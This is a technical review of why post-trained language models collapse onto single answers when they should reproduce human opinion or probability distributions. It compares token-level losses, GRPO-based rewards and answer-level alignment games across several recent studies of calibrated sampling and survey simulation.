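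Changing the option order and the phrasing accounted for nearly all of the improvement on a subset of 13 questions. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words produced 13% of the improvement, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15%.

If a model always picks the first option listed, shuffling the options makes its pooled answers uniform, and a uniform spread can score better than a collapsed one without containing any information about opinions. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that the gain from varied prompts is not only this flattening. With varied prompts, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas had the same sign as Pew's on 76% of the questions they could compare, up from 64%. In Qwen3 8B, the pooled answers were also closer to the model's own stated percentages (a total variation distance of 0.291) than to uniform (0.360). But flattening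 may still explain some of the gain. On eight questions with two options, the method raised the error of the tuned Qwen2.5 model from 0.150 to 0.222.

### Do annotators prefer typical text?

None of this explains why post-training should favor one answer when several are equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces the problem to the people who rate replies. According to this account, annotators tend to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar reply is just as good, and the reward that a model learns from has two parts:

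reward(y) = true quality(y) + α ln base(y)

Here base(y) is the base model's probability of reply y, a measure of how typical the reply is. To estimate α, the paper uses 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings. Both replies in a pair had the same correctness rating, so that rating could not explain a preference for one over the other. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. A positive α means that more typical replies got higher helpfulness ratings.

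Standard preference training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. Among replies of equal quality, the solution is

tuned(y) ∝ base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

This works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ. A 70/30 split in the base model becomes about 99/1 at γ = 5. To get GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 from a 70/30 base, γ would have to be about 17, and sampling at a temperature of about 17 would restore the 70/30 split.

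The account also explains why a model can still state a varied distribution after training. Training concentrates probability on the most typical whole reply. For a request for a joke about coffee, that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a varied list. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompting method that relies on this, and reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing.

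Typicality bias probably isn't the only cause. In OLMo-2, sampling got worse during supervised training, before the model was trained on any comparisons between replies. Mistral's public description of its 7B model mentions no training on human preferences, yet the tuned version sampled much worse than the base. Jang and colleagues suggest a more general cause that doesn't require biased annotators. When training scores each answer separately, the model does best by repeating the highest-scoring one.

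Ansari's data fit the theory only in part. Sharpening should strengthen tendencies that the base model already has. The ends of the range fit this prediction: base models gave the lowest and highest numbers 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. Multiples of 10 did not fit. With the endpoints left out, base models gave them 0.92 to 1.12 times as often as an even spread would predict, and tuned models gave them no more than 0.12 times as often as that same even spread. Sharpening alone would not be expected to create this avoidance of round numbers, though the prompts for the two kinds of model weren't identical.

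### Is a source of randomness missing?

Another explanation is that language models have no usable way to produce randomness. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) conclude that current models lack a "functional internal sampler". They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. When the models wrote 1,000 draws in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%. A test with 1,000 draws can detect even small errors, but many of the errors were large. For an event with a 70% chance, seven of the models were off by about 30 percentage points in separate calls, the error a model would make if it always gave the more likely outcome.

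*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was prompted to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. In 1,024 calls, it chose server C about 70% of the time, B about 30%, and the other two almost never.

The same researchers then put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more could convert it into a digit from 0 to 9 without detectable bias, and Gemini 3 Pro could convert it into a draw from a mixture of two bell curves. These models could therefore do the arithmetic that sampling requires. The bias returned when a model had to make up its own starting number for a random-number algorithm.

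Jang and colleagues found the same problem when they had GPT-4o sample step by step. They asked it to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. Over 200 calls, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

The decoder draws a random number for each token, so a language model doesn't need its own source of randomness. To answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it only has to assign those probabilities to the two letters. Jang and colleagues therefore describe the failure as one of "calibration, not randomness", and Ansari's exact probabilities support them. The step-by-step method fails for the same reason, since the model also assigns uneven probabilities to the digits of its "random" number.

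The randomness explanation is stronger when the model reasons at length before it answers. The probability that it answers A is then a sum over all the reasoning texts it could write, and nothing in ordinary training makes that sum equal 0.7.

In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models for hundreds of draws in one reply and recorded the probabilities at every step. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 usually put over 90% of the probability on a single number, and the overall frequencies came out roughly right only because that number kept changing. GPT-4o spread its probability much more when the target was nearly flat. So although GPT-4o gave the same answer in 200 separate calls, it can spread its next-token probabilities, at least when it has a list of earlier draws to continue.

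### What each explanation implies for a repair

If post-training has distorted a model's probabilities, training with a loss that compares them with a target distribution should be able to correct them. The weight test suggests that undoing the post-training would recover only the base model's accuracy, so matching targets with several uneven options would require more than that.

Typicality bias is in the ratings, so a better training algorithm applied to the same ratings would still produce a collapsed model. Training on a target distribution could counteract the collapse, but another round of ordinary preference training afterwards might well bring it back.

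If models lack a necessary component, training should help little, or only on the distributions it covers, and the practical solution is to supply random numbers from outside. But the researchers who favor this explanation don't rule out a training solution. Zhao and colleagues say their results don't prove that future training methods can't work. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* cites earlier evidence that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn randomness through special training, though it considers an external sampler more practical.

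Early results suggest that training can help. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a small Qwen model to sample from distributions given in the prompt. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of answering "Heads" fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high.

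## What does a loss on next-token probabilities teach?

Unlike the prompt for a biased coin, a survey question doesn't contain the percentages, so the model has to learn from past surveys how a group's answers tend to divide. A common method is to adjust the model until the probabilities it gives the option letters match the survey results.

### One training step

Each prompt specifies a group and a question. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask how someone from a given country would answer, list the options with letters, and end the prompt with the start of a reply that stops just before the letter.

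The training program applies softmax to the logits of the option letters only, which gives the rescaled next-token distribution. It then computes the forward KL from the survey shares to this distribution and uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the KL. It repeats this for thousands of question-group pairs. Most of these projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

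The size of each correction follows from the formula for the loss. Write z(i) for the logit of option i, Q(i) for its rescaled share, and P(i) for the share of people who chose it. With all sums over the options,

forward KL = Σ P(i) ln P(i) − Σ P(i) z(i) + ln Σ exp(z(j))

The first term depends only on the survey. The derivative of the second with respect to z(i) is −P(i), and the derivative of the third is Q(i), so

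gradient for option i = Q(i) − P(i)

The gradient of the loss with respect to an answer's logit is the model's share minus the human share. In the worked example, where the target is 70/30 and the rescaled letter probabilities split 95/5, the gradient is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Training moves against the gradient, so A's logit falls and B's rises. A starts 2.94 nats ahead of B, and the correction reaches zero when the lead has shrunk to 0.85 nats, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The correction is also strong when a model has collapsed onto one answer, with a gradient of 0.299 for A at 99.9/0.1.

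### What happens to the other text

In the worked example, the model also put a probability of 0.40 on replies that begin with something other than A or B. The logits of those tokens don't appear in the loss, so their gradient is zero. Adding the same number to the logits of both letters changes the option mass but not the loss, so a model with 60% of its probability on the letters can have the same loss as one with 0.6%.

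The option mass can even fall while the loss improves. Suppose training could move the two logits directly, lowering A's and raising B's by equal amounts until the letters split 70/30. The probabilities of A, B and all other tokens would go from 0.57, 0.03 and 0.40 to about 0.29, 0.12 and 0.58. The loss would reach zero, but the option mass would drop from 0.60 to 0.42, because lowering A frees more probability than raising B takes up. Real training changes weights that all tokens share, so the other logits move as well, but the loss doesn't control where they go.

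Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, use a loss without this gap. They skip the rescaling and take the model's probability p(i) for each valid answer as it stands:

loss = −Σ P(i) ln p(i)

This loss is the usual cross-entropy of language modelling, applied to several answers at once. It equals the forward KL from the target to the unrescaled probabilities, plus a constant. Since p(i) is the rescaled share times the option mass, the loss also equals the rescaled forward KL, plus the same constant, minus the logarithm of the option mass. The last term penalises probability on anything other than the options. The gradient for any token's logit is now its full probability minus its target share, which is zero for tokens outside the options.

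| | A | B | All other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Gradient of the rescaled loss | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient of the unrescaled loss | −0.13 | −0.27 | +0.40 |

The rescaled loss lowers A's logit because A's share of the probability on the answer letters is too large, while the unrescaled loss raises it because A's probability of 0.57 is below the target of 0.70. A model with 0.70 on A and 0.30 on B minimizes both losses, but smaller probabilities in the same ratio also minimize the rescaled loss. The unrescaled loss also pushes the probability of every other opening toward zero, including refusals, which may or may not be desirable.

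### One pass, and no sampling

A token loss is appealing partly because a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of every letter, without sampling. The loss is also differentiable. A sampled answer is either A or B, so a training program can't differentiate through it and has to estimate from many replies how a change in the weights would affect the split.

A third advantage is that one training example can contain the whole distribution. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared this with two older ways of presenting the same survey results to a small model, Llama 2 7B. One gives the model only the most popular answer, with a target of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. The other copies each question 50 or 100 times and pairs each copy with one answer, so that the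 answers appear in the same proportions as in the survey.

Training on the most popular answer reduced the average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA only from 0.173 to 0.163. Copying each question 50 times brought it to 0.110, copying it 100 times to 0.107, and training on the full distribution to 0.106. The last three results should be close, because the average gradient over the copies is again Q(i) − P(i), apart from rounding. Suh and colleagues argue that the full distribution's advantage is larger than rounding can explain, but they estimate the rounding error at 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100, and the advantages here are only 0.004 and 0.001. The practical reason to use the full distribution is that it needs a fiftieth or a hundredth of the data.

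### Training on 70,000 survey results

The dataset behind this comparison, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers to a question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew polls that OpinionQA doesn't include. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and are only for testing. The prompts describe 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Hindus or people with incomes below $30,000, through an earlier survey question that the respondent has already answered. Suh and colleagues keep "Refused" as an ordinary lettered option, so the model also learns how often people decline to answer. They don't specify whether they rescale the letters' probabilities.

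They trained four models and measured the Wasserstein distance to the groups' real answers. For the "stated" rows below, they showed the model five similar questions with the group's actual percentages and asked it to write the percentages for a new one.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA: letters, before training | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
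| OpinionQA: stated, before training | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| OpinionQA: letters, after training | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey: letters, before training | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey: stated, before training | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.182 |
| General Social Survey: letters, after training | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

A uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA, so the smaller models' probabilities for the answer letters held almost no useful information before training. Resampling the human respondents gives about 0.03, which is roughly the best score that survey noise allows. Suh and colleagues report an improvement on OpinionQA of 32% to 46% over the best alternative. The figures in the table give 32% to 40%, which is still a large gain on questions the models had not seen in training.

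The stated percentages did worse than the letter probabilities in six of the eight comparisons. This seems to contradict the 2024 benchmark by Meister and colleagues, but all the models compared here are base models. They had not been trained to follow an instruction to write out percentages, and their letter probabilities had not gone through the post-training that distorts a chat model's. Suh and colleagues also suspect that their prompt format was partly to blame. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether a chat model's stated percentages would do better than its letter probabilities.

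They did train one chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on the probabilities of its answer letters. Before training, it scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, much worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Training brought it to 0.109, almost level with the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey it improved from 0.383 to 0.148, but the base model got to 0.121. A loss on the letter probabilities can evidently undo most of the collapse onto one letter, though in this case the improvement carried over less well to a new survey.

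Further tests suggest that the models learned something about the groups. Suh and colleagues compared the model's answers for one level of education with the real answers of people at another. After training, the mismatch grew as the two levels got further apart, much as it does between the real groups, although the training data had covered only two of the six levels. The base model did not show this pattern. But training the three smaller models on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement, so much of what they learned was probably not very specific.

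### The wrong country in the prompt

Cao and colleagues ran a more direct check. They trained seven models on the World Values Survey, using 46 countries and one block of questions, and tested them on new countries, new questions, or both. Then they repeated the tests with the country in each prompt replaced by a random one. If a model has learned what Kenyans think, its predictions should match Kenyans' answers less well when the prompt names Peru instead.

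The table gives their scores for the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B. The score is 1 − JSD, so higher is better.

| | Chat, before | Chat, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests, right country | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Average of five tests, random country | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.787 |
| New questions only, right country | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
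| New questions only, random country | 0.574 | 0.756 | 0.748 | 0.756 |

The chat model gained 0.210 on average when the prompt named the right country. With a random country it still scored 0.786, 0.173 above its starting score. So about four fifths of the gain did not depend on naming the right country. The model had mostly learned how people typically spread their answers over options like these. The paper's text reports a larger effect, an average drop of 16.7% with random countries, but the scores in its table imply a drop of about 3%.

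The control is imperfect because countries agree on many questions, and on those even a flawless model would do only slightly worse when asked about the wrong country. But Cao and colleagues also found that their models' answers varied less between countries than people's real answers did, both before and after training, so the models were missing real differences.

The gain looks smaller still when compared with the base model. On new questions, the base model scored 0.749 without any training on surveys, and the chat model reached only 0.777 with it. Most of the chat model's improvement on these questions only recovered what it had lost in post-training. Training on surveys raised the base model's score by only 0.021, although its Wasserstein distance fell by 16%, from 0.097 to 0.081. The gains were much larger for new countries on questions that were in the training data. For African countries,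 the base model's score rose from 0.768 to 0.858.

The chat model may also have learned to associate some responses with the option letters rather than the answers themselves. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options at test time, its score on new questions fell from 0.777 to 0.753, about as much as when they named a random country. On familiar questions in African countries, it fell from 0.881 to 0.820.

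They also tried other losses, and forward KL did best on every test. The comparison is hard to interpret because they don't define their cross-entropy loss. It did clearly worse than forward KL, but cross-entropy against the full survey distribution has exactly the same gradient as forward KL, so they must have used some other target, perhaps a single answer per question. Suh and colleagues found that training on forward KL gave about the same Wasserstein distance as training on Wasserstein distance itself. They kept forward KL because it doesn't require the options to have an order.

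### Small groups and noisy targets

A survey of a few thousand people may include only a dozen rural women over 60 who distrust political parties. Their answers are a poor estimate of what all such women think, and a loss that rewards a model for matching them exactly also rewards it for matching the noise. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) ask whether a trained model is any closer to the true distribution of answers than its training data. If it isn't, a researcher who already has survey answers to a question could use those instead of the model.

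The study took 20 questions from each of five large surveys, trained on random samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents, and treated the full survey as the truth. The samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full survey (on a different scale from the SubPOP figures). Ordinary training on the answer letters gave 0.121 for Qwen3 4B, a little better than its training data, and 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, slightly worse.

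As a remedy, Huang, Li and Shao add a second phase of training on the differences between groups. They reason that a model may fail to predict how many people like sports cars but can still predict that younger people like them more. From many pairs of groups whose descriptions differ in one respect, such as living in a town or in the countryside, they estimate how the answers shift at each quantile. The median answer might be one point lower in the countryside, for example. They apply this shift to the model's distribution for the larger group and use the result as the training target for the smaller one.

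This reduced the distance to 0.106 for Qwen3 4B and 0.113 for Llama 3 8B. The two-phase method also beat the training data in at least 94% of the groups in every survey, while ordinary training did so in 48% to 63%. The method assumes that the trait separating two groups has much the same effect whatever their other traits. This is often false, though the results held up on surveys where background traits were presumably correlated. The gains on entirely new questions are less certain. The paper's scores for ordinary training of its two Qwen3 models are identical to those Cao and colleagues published for different models, so that comparison isn't like for like.

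Distribution Shift Alignment, as the method is known, also differs from the others in its formula for the loss, which is reverse KL. Its gradient is

gradient for option i = Q(i) × (ln(Q(i)/P(i)) − reverse KL)

In the 95/5 example, this gives a gradient of 0.10 for A instead of 0.25. The difference is far greater in a collapsed model. At 99.9/0.1, the reverse-KL gradient is only 0.006, compared with 0.299 for forward KL, because the factor Q(i) shrinks the contribution of an answer that the model almost never gives. This makes reverse KL poorly suited to repairing a chat model. Reverse KL is also infinite when nobody in a group chose an option to which the model gives nonzero probability, which must happen often in small groups. Huang, Li and Shao describe their first phase as the same approach as that of Suh and Cao, who both used forward KL, so the printed formula may be a slip.

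### Answers of more than one token

Reading a single letter works only if the first token identifies the answer. Suppose the model writes its answer out in words, and the target is 30% "very likely", 30% "somewhat likely", 20% "somewhat unlikely" and 20% "very unlikely". The first word should be "very" and "somewhat" equally often, so you can't tell from it whether people think the event is likely.

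A prefix tree solves this by giving every step its own target. After "very", the next word should be "likely" in 60% of cases and "unlikely" in 40%, because those answers have shares of 30% and 20%. In general,

target for the next token = share of answers that begin with the text so far plus that token / share of answers that begin with the text so far

One answer must not be the beginning of another, the way "1" is the beginning of "10" on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding an end marker to every answer prevents this.

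They trained three chat models on whole answers with the unrescaled loss. Before training, Llama 2 13B picked 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Afterwards its choices were nearly even. Training on 200 first names raised the number of different names it produced in 1,000 calls from 129 to 490, and most of the names were not among the 200. Training on five of six kinds of request, such as fruits, countries and occupations, also made the answers to the sixth more varied.

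Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used the prefix tree to train 12 models to draw numbers from distributions described in the prompt. They compared soft targets, which give the full set of probabilities at each step of an answer, with hard targets, which are single answers drawn at random from the distribution and used with ordinary cross-entropy. Averaged over many draws, hard targets are equivalent to soft ones, just as copied survey questions are equivalent to the full distribution.

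The results support this. On types of distribution that were not in the training data, the forward KL of Qwen3 14B fell from 3.27 to 0.31 with both soft and hard targets. The answers in separate calls improved too, and their Wasserstein distance typically fell by a factor of two to four across the models. Training took 189 steps with soft targets and 1,988 with hard targets. When Baldelli and colleagues trained four models on soft targets for about as many steps as on hard ones, the results were statistically indistinguishable on this task. They didn't try hard targets with fewer steps, so it is unknown how many steps soft targets save.

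Baldelli and colleagues also reimplemented the method of Zhang and colleagues, which has the same ideal solution but different training data. On the same test it brought Qwen3 14B only to 1.80. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this to the targets, which are all uniform in the data that Zhang and colleagues released. Training only on uniform targets doesn't teach a model to produce an uneven split such as 70/30.

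The two studies show that this kind of loss can change how a model spreads its answers, including on tasks outside the training data. They don't test knowledge of public opinion, because the prompts either describe the distribution or ask for any random item. SubPOP and the World Values Survey provide better evidence on whether the loss can also teach the model what the spread should be.

### The answer has to come at once

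All of these losses assume that the model answers immediately. Baldelli and colleagues switched reasoning off during training. Three of the models that Cao and colleagues trained were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, but they applied the loss to the letter straight after the prompt. When such a model is allowed to reason, it begins its reply with reasoning, so this training adjusts letter probabilities at a point where the model would not normally write a letter.

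Training for immediate answers can also damage reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with soft targets, and its score on 100 arithmetic problems fell from 62% to 2%. The effect varied greatly between models, and Qwen3 14B's score rose from 86% to 90%. Baldelli and colleagues think that learning to give short, direct answers may have made the models less likely to work through the problems.

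Moving the loss to the letter after the reasoning creates a different problem, because the model can learn to disregard its own reasoning. Suppose training makes A 70% likely and B 30% likely after every reasoning text. The sampled answers will then also split 70/30, but a text that argues firmly for A will end in B three times out of ten.

For the answers to follow from the reasoning, about 70% of the reasoning texts would have to lead to A and 30% to B. Training then has to target the sampled distribution itself, and must estimate it from sampled replies because no single pass through the model gives it.

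## What does rewarding sampled answers teach?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring each of its replies separately. This makes it awkward for training the sampled distribution, which is a property of many replies. When the target is 70% A and 30% B, an error can only be in the proportions, not in any single answer of A or B.

The simplest scoring rule, which gives 1 point for matching a real respondent's answer and 0 otherwise, makes the problem worse. If nothing in the prompt shows who belongs to the 30%, the model scores highest by always answering A.

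### Why a shared score cancels out

A popular method for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model limits how much the model changes.

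In mathematics, you can score each reply by whether its answer is correct. For a distribution, you could compare the whole group of replies with the target and give every reply the same score. If a group of ten replies has nine As and one B, its total variation distance (TV) from a 70/30 target is 0.2, so every reply scores −0.2. The average is also −0.2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues tried this in a short pilot run, and the gradient was zero at all ten steps.

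They then split 256 replies into four subgroups of 64 and gave each reply its subgroup's score minus the average of the four. The advantages were no longer zero, but a subgroup with too many As lowered the probability of its few Bs along with its As. After 600 training steps, the median TV on most of the training targets was 0.55, about the same as at the start.

The subgroup score can also favor a model that doesn't match the target over one that does, because it measures how close 64 answers come to the target, and even a perfect sampler misses by some amount. Suppose one answer has a share of 90% and 64 rare answers divide the other 10% equally. In groups of 64, a perfect sampler misses this target by 0.106 on average. A model that always gives the common answer misses by exactly 0.1, so it gets the better score.

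### A separate reward for each answer

Arabi and colleagues solve the problem with a reward that they call the witness advantage, after a function that statisticians use to show where two distributions differ:

reward = 2 × (target share of the reply's answer − share of the other replies that gave the same answer)

The table applies it to the group with nine As and one B.

| | Each A | The B |
|---|---|---|
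| Target share | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Share among the other nine replies | 0.889 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.378 | +0.600 |
| Advantage, after subtracting the average of −0.280 | −0.098 | +0.880 |

Training now makes B much more likely and each A slightly less likely. The formula leaves out the reply being scored because including it would push the model towards giving fewer distinct answers. If the B reply were included, for example, B's share would be 0.1 and the reply's reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

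The reward comes with a mathematical guarantee. The other replies are independent draws from the model, so the share of them that give an answer equals, on average, the model's true probability of that answer. The average reward for an answer is therefore 2 × (target − probability), which is minus the derivative of

squared distance = Σ (probability − target)²

So each update reduces, on average, the squared distance, which is zero only when the model matches the target. This holds for any group of two or more replies, as long as nothing else is added to the update.

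GRPO does add something, because it subtracts the group's average, and the average depends on the reply it is subtracted from. This creates a small push towards the more common answers. If no option has a very small share, the model settles at

target + (target − even split) / (G − 2)

where G is the number of replies in the group. For a 70/30 target, the model would settle at 70.3% A with groups of 64 and at 72.5% with groups of ten. With groups of two, the formula breaks down and the best strategy is to answer A every time. The shift is never more than 1/(G − 2) in TV, or 0.016 for groups of 64. These results ignore the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original answers.

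### Rare answers

A simpler reward would give +1 for an answer that is too rare in the group and −1 for one that is too common. This works for common answers but goes wrong for rare ones. Suppose an answer has a target share of 0.001 and the group has 64 replies. Its share among the other 63 is either zero, which is below the target, or at least 1/63, which is far above it. The reward is therefore +1 whenever no other reply gives this answer and −1 whenever one does. These balance when the chance that no other reply gives it is one half:

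(1 − p)^63 = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.011

Training therefore pushes the model up to about eleven times the target share, and the result would be the same for a target of 0.005. The full witness advantage avoids this because its penalties and rewards differ in size. The rare answer gets a reward of only 0.002 when no other reply gives it, and a penalty of about 0.03 when one other reply does.

Arabi and colleagues confirmed the difference in experiments. On targets with a long tail of rare outcomes, the final median TV was 0.60 with the sign-only reward and 0.10 with the witness advantage. On the other training targets, the results were close, at 0.151 and 0.132 respectively. Most survey questions have a few options with shares well above 1/63, so the sign-only reward might be enough for many of them, though not for answers that very few people give.

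A different problem arises when the model almost never gives one of the answers. Suppose a model answers A 99.9% of the time and the target is 70/30. About 94% of its groups of 64 samples contain no B, so all the rewards in those groups are equal and cancel out. Averaged over all groups, the gradient on A's logit is only about 0.001, compared with 0.299 for the forward-KL loss on next-token probabilities. With GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 nats on the 70/30 prompt, B would appear in roughly one group in 40,000. Rewarding sampled answers can correct a model that gives the minority answer too rarely, but it works slowly when the model almost never gives that answer.

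### Results on a small model

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was less collapsed than this. The training prompts covered 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins, and each prompt described the distribution to draw from. Training took 600 steps, or about an hour on one GPU. They then tested the model on 100 distributions from five new families, such as the highest roll among several dice.

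Their error measure is excess TV, the measured TV minus the TV a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. They also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU and its ability to follow instructions with IFEval.

| | Excess TV, new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
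| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Training with the witness advantage gave the lowest error and barely changed the model's other abilities. Cross-entropy, the token loss applied to whole answers without rescaling, lowered the MMLU score by 10 points and the IFEval score by 23.

This is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it looks. Arabi and colleagues did not tune the cross-entropy training to preserve abilities. It had no KL penalty and used five times the learning rate, so the damage may come from these settings rather than the loss. Cross-entropy also did better on the families it was trained on. Excluding long-tailed targets, its excess TV was 0.053 against 0.101 on the training targets, and 0.094 against 0.161 on new parameters of the same families.

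The improvement on new families is also hard to interpret. The witness advantage removed 34% to 39% of the excess TV on these families. The repaired group score, which had failed on the training targets, still removed 25% to 31%, and the uncertainty intervals of the two overlapped at every group size. In a separate comparison, training on a single distribution removed 33%, as much as training on fifteen families, although the resulting model hardly used the parameters in the prompt and got worse on two of the five new families. Some of the average improvement therefore seems to come from a general change in how the model spreads its numbers.

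The results on opinion questions are more impressive. Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on 800 prompts about drawing a ball from an urn and 800 from GlobalOpinionQA. They then tested it on new prompts of both kinds and on the book ratings collected by Meister and colleagues.

| | Excess TV before | Excess TV after | Share removed, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.04 | 80–91% |
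| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.26 | 0.03 | 86–92% |
| Book ratings | 0.48 | 0.15 | 61–72% |
| Urns and opinions, no percentages in the prompt | 0.31 | 0.11 | 56–69% |

The training data included no book prompts and none of the test questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points, a small drop but more than the test's margin of error.

In the first three rows, however, the prompt lists the target percentages. The model had to sample from a distribution it was given, so these results don't show that it learned anything about public opinion. The last row is better evidence, because the model had to work out the distribution from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. But that row combines counting with knowledge of opinions, and Arabi and colleagues did not repeat the test with random countries, a check Cao and colleagues had made for the token loss. The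 model could have improved its score simply by spreading its answers more evenly.

The title *Sample What You Say* also suggests that the model could state the distributions correctly, which was only partly true. For five of six families, it named the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But when Arabi and colleagues asked it to list outcomes with their probabilities, the lists had a median TV of 0.71 from the target, no better than its samples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can evidently repeat "p = 0.551" without being able to work out the resulting percentages. GPT-4o, by contrast, could write out the percentages accurately but did not sample from them. It is an open question whether the witness advantage would work as well on a large model with GPT-4o's problem.

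### Changing the mix of reasoning texts

All these replies were at most 24 tokens long, which leaves no room for reasoning. When a model reasons first, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning texts that lead to it. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study objectives that depend only on this sum. Their general form is

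loss = (penalty on the distribution of final answers) + β × (KL divergence from the original model's full replies)

The penalty can measure the distance to any target. Because nobody can compute the sum or its gradient directly, Mohri and colleagues turn the problem into a game between the model and a second player, which chooses an auxiliary distribution q over the final answers. In practice, the program estimates q from a group of replies, rewards each reply with the logarithm of the probability that q gives its answer, updates the model with GRPO, and repeats. They prove that the game has the same solution as the original problem when the penalty is convex.

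For any fixed q, the model's best response is

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability of the reply × q(its final answer)

This formula describes what training should ideally do to the reasoning. Suppose 95% of the original replies end in A and the target is 70% A and 30% B. To match the target exactly, each reply ending in A must become about 26% less likely, and each reply ending in B six times as likely. The relative probabilities of replies with the same answer don't change, so the model keeps its old arguments for A and for B and only changes how often it uses each kind.

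Without the KL penalty, a model could get the same reward by arguing for A and then writing B in some of its replies. The original model rarely does this, so changing the split this way incurs a large penalty. Discouraging such mismatches is the main advantage over putting a token loss on the letter after the reasoning, which directly encourages the model to disregard what it has just written.

The auxiliary distribution q is not the survey result itself. If it were, the formula would multiply 95/5 by 70/30 and produce about 98/2, which is even more one-sided than the original. The reward also has to take into account how often the model already gives each answer. For matching a known distribution, Mohri and colleagues propose

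reward = ln(target share) − ln(model's current share)

For the group with nine As and one B, this reward is −0.25 for each A and +1.10 for the B. It produces the gradient of reverse KL, so it also does little to raise the probability of answers that the model almost never gives.

Estimating the logarithm from a small group introduces another error. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, show that the logarithm of a share estimated from K replies is too low on average by about

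(1 − share) / (2K × share)

With 16 replies, the error is 0.28 for an answer with a true share of 10%, but only 0.013 for one with a true share of 70%. If an answer doesn't appear in the group, the logarithm of its estimated share is undefined. The witness advantage avoids this error because it uses the estimated share, not its logarithm.

The original paper's experiments with language models trained three small models to give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, which raised accuracy on school mathematics by 3 to 9 percentage points. This training rewards agreement, whereas matching a divided population requires answers that differ. The experiments didn't test the reward for matching a target, so for opinions the framework remains a theoretical result.

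### Preferences as a source of rewards

Preference training also rewards whole replies, and it can distort a distribution even when the comparisons come from a representative group. Its usual model assumes that if 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, A's reward is higher by ln(7/3), or 0.85. With a KL penalty of weight β, the tuned model's odds are then

odds of A to B = original odds × exp(0.85/β)

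If the original model is evenly split, β = 1 gives exactly 70/30. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 4,800 to one in favor of the majority answer. Ordinary preference training can therefore turn a 70% majority into near-certainty even when the ratings are unbiased.

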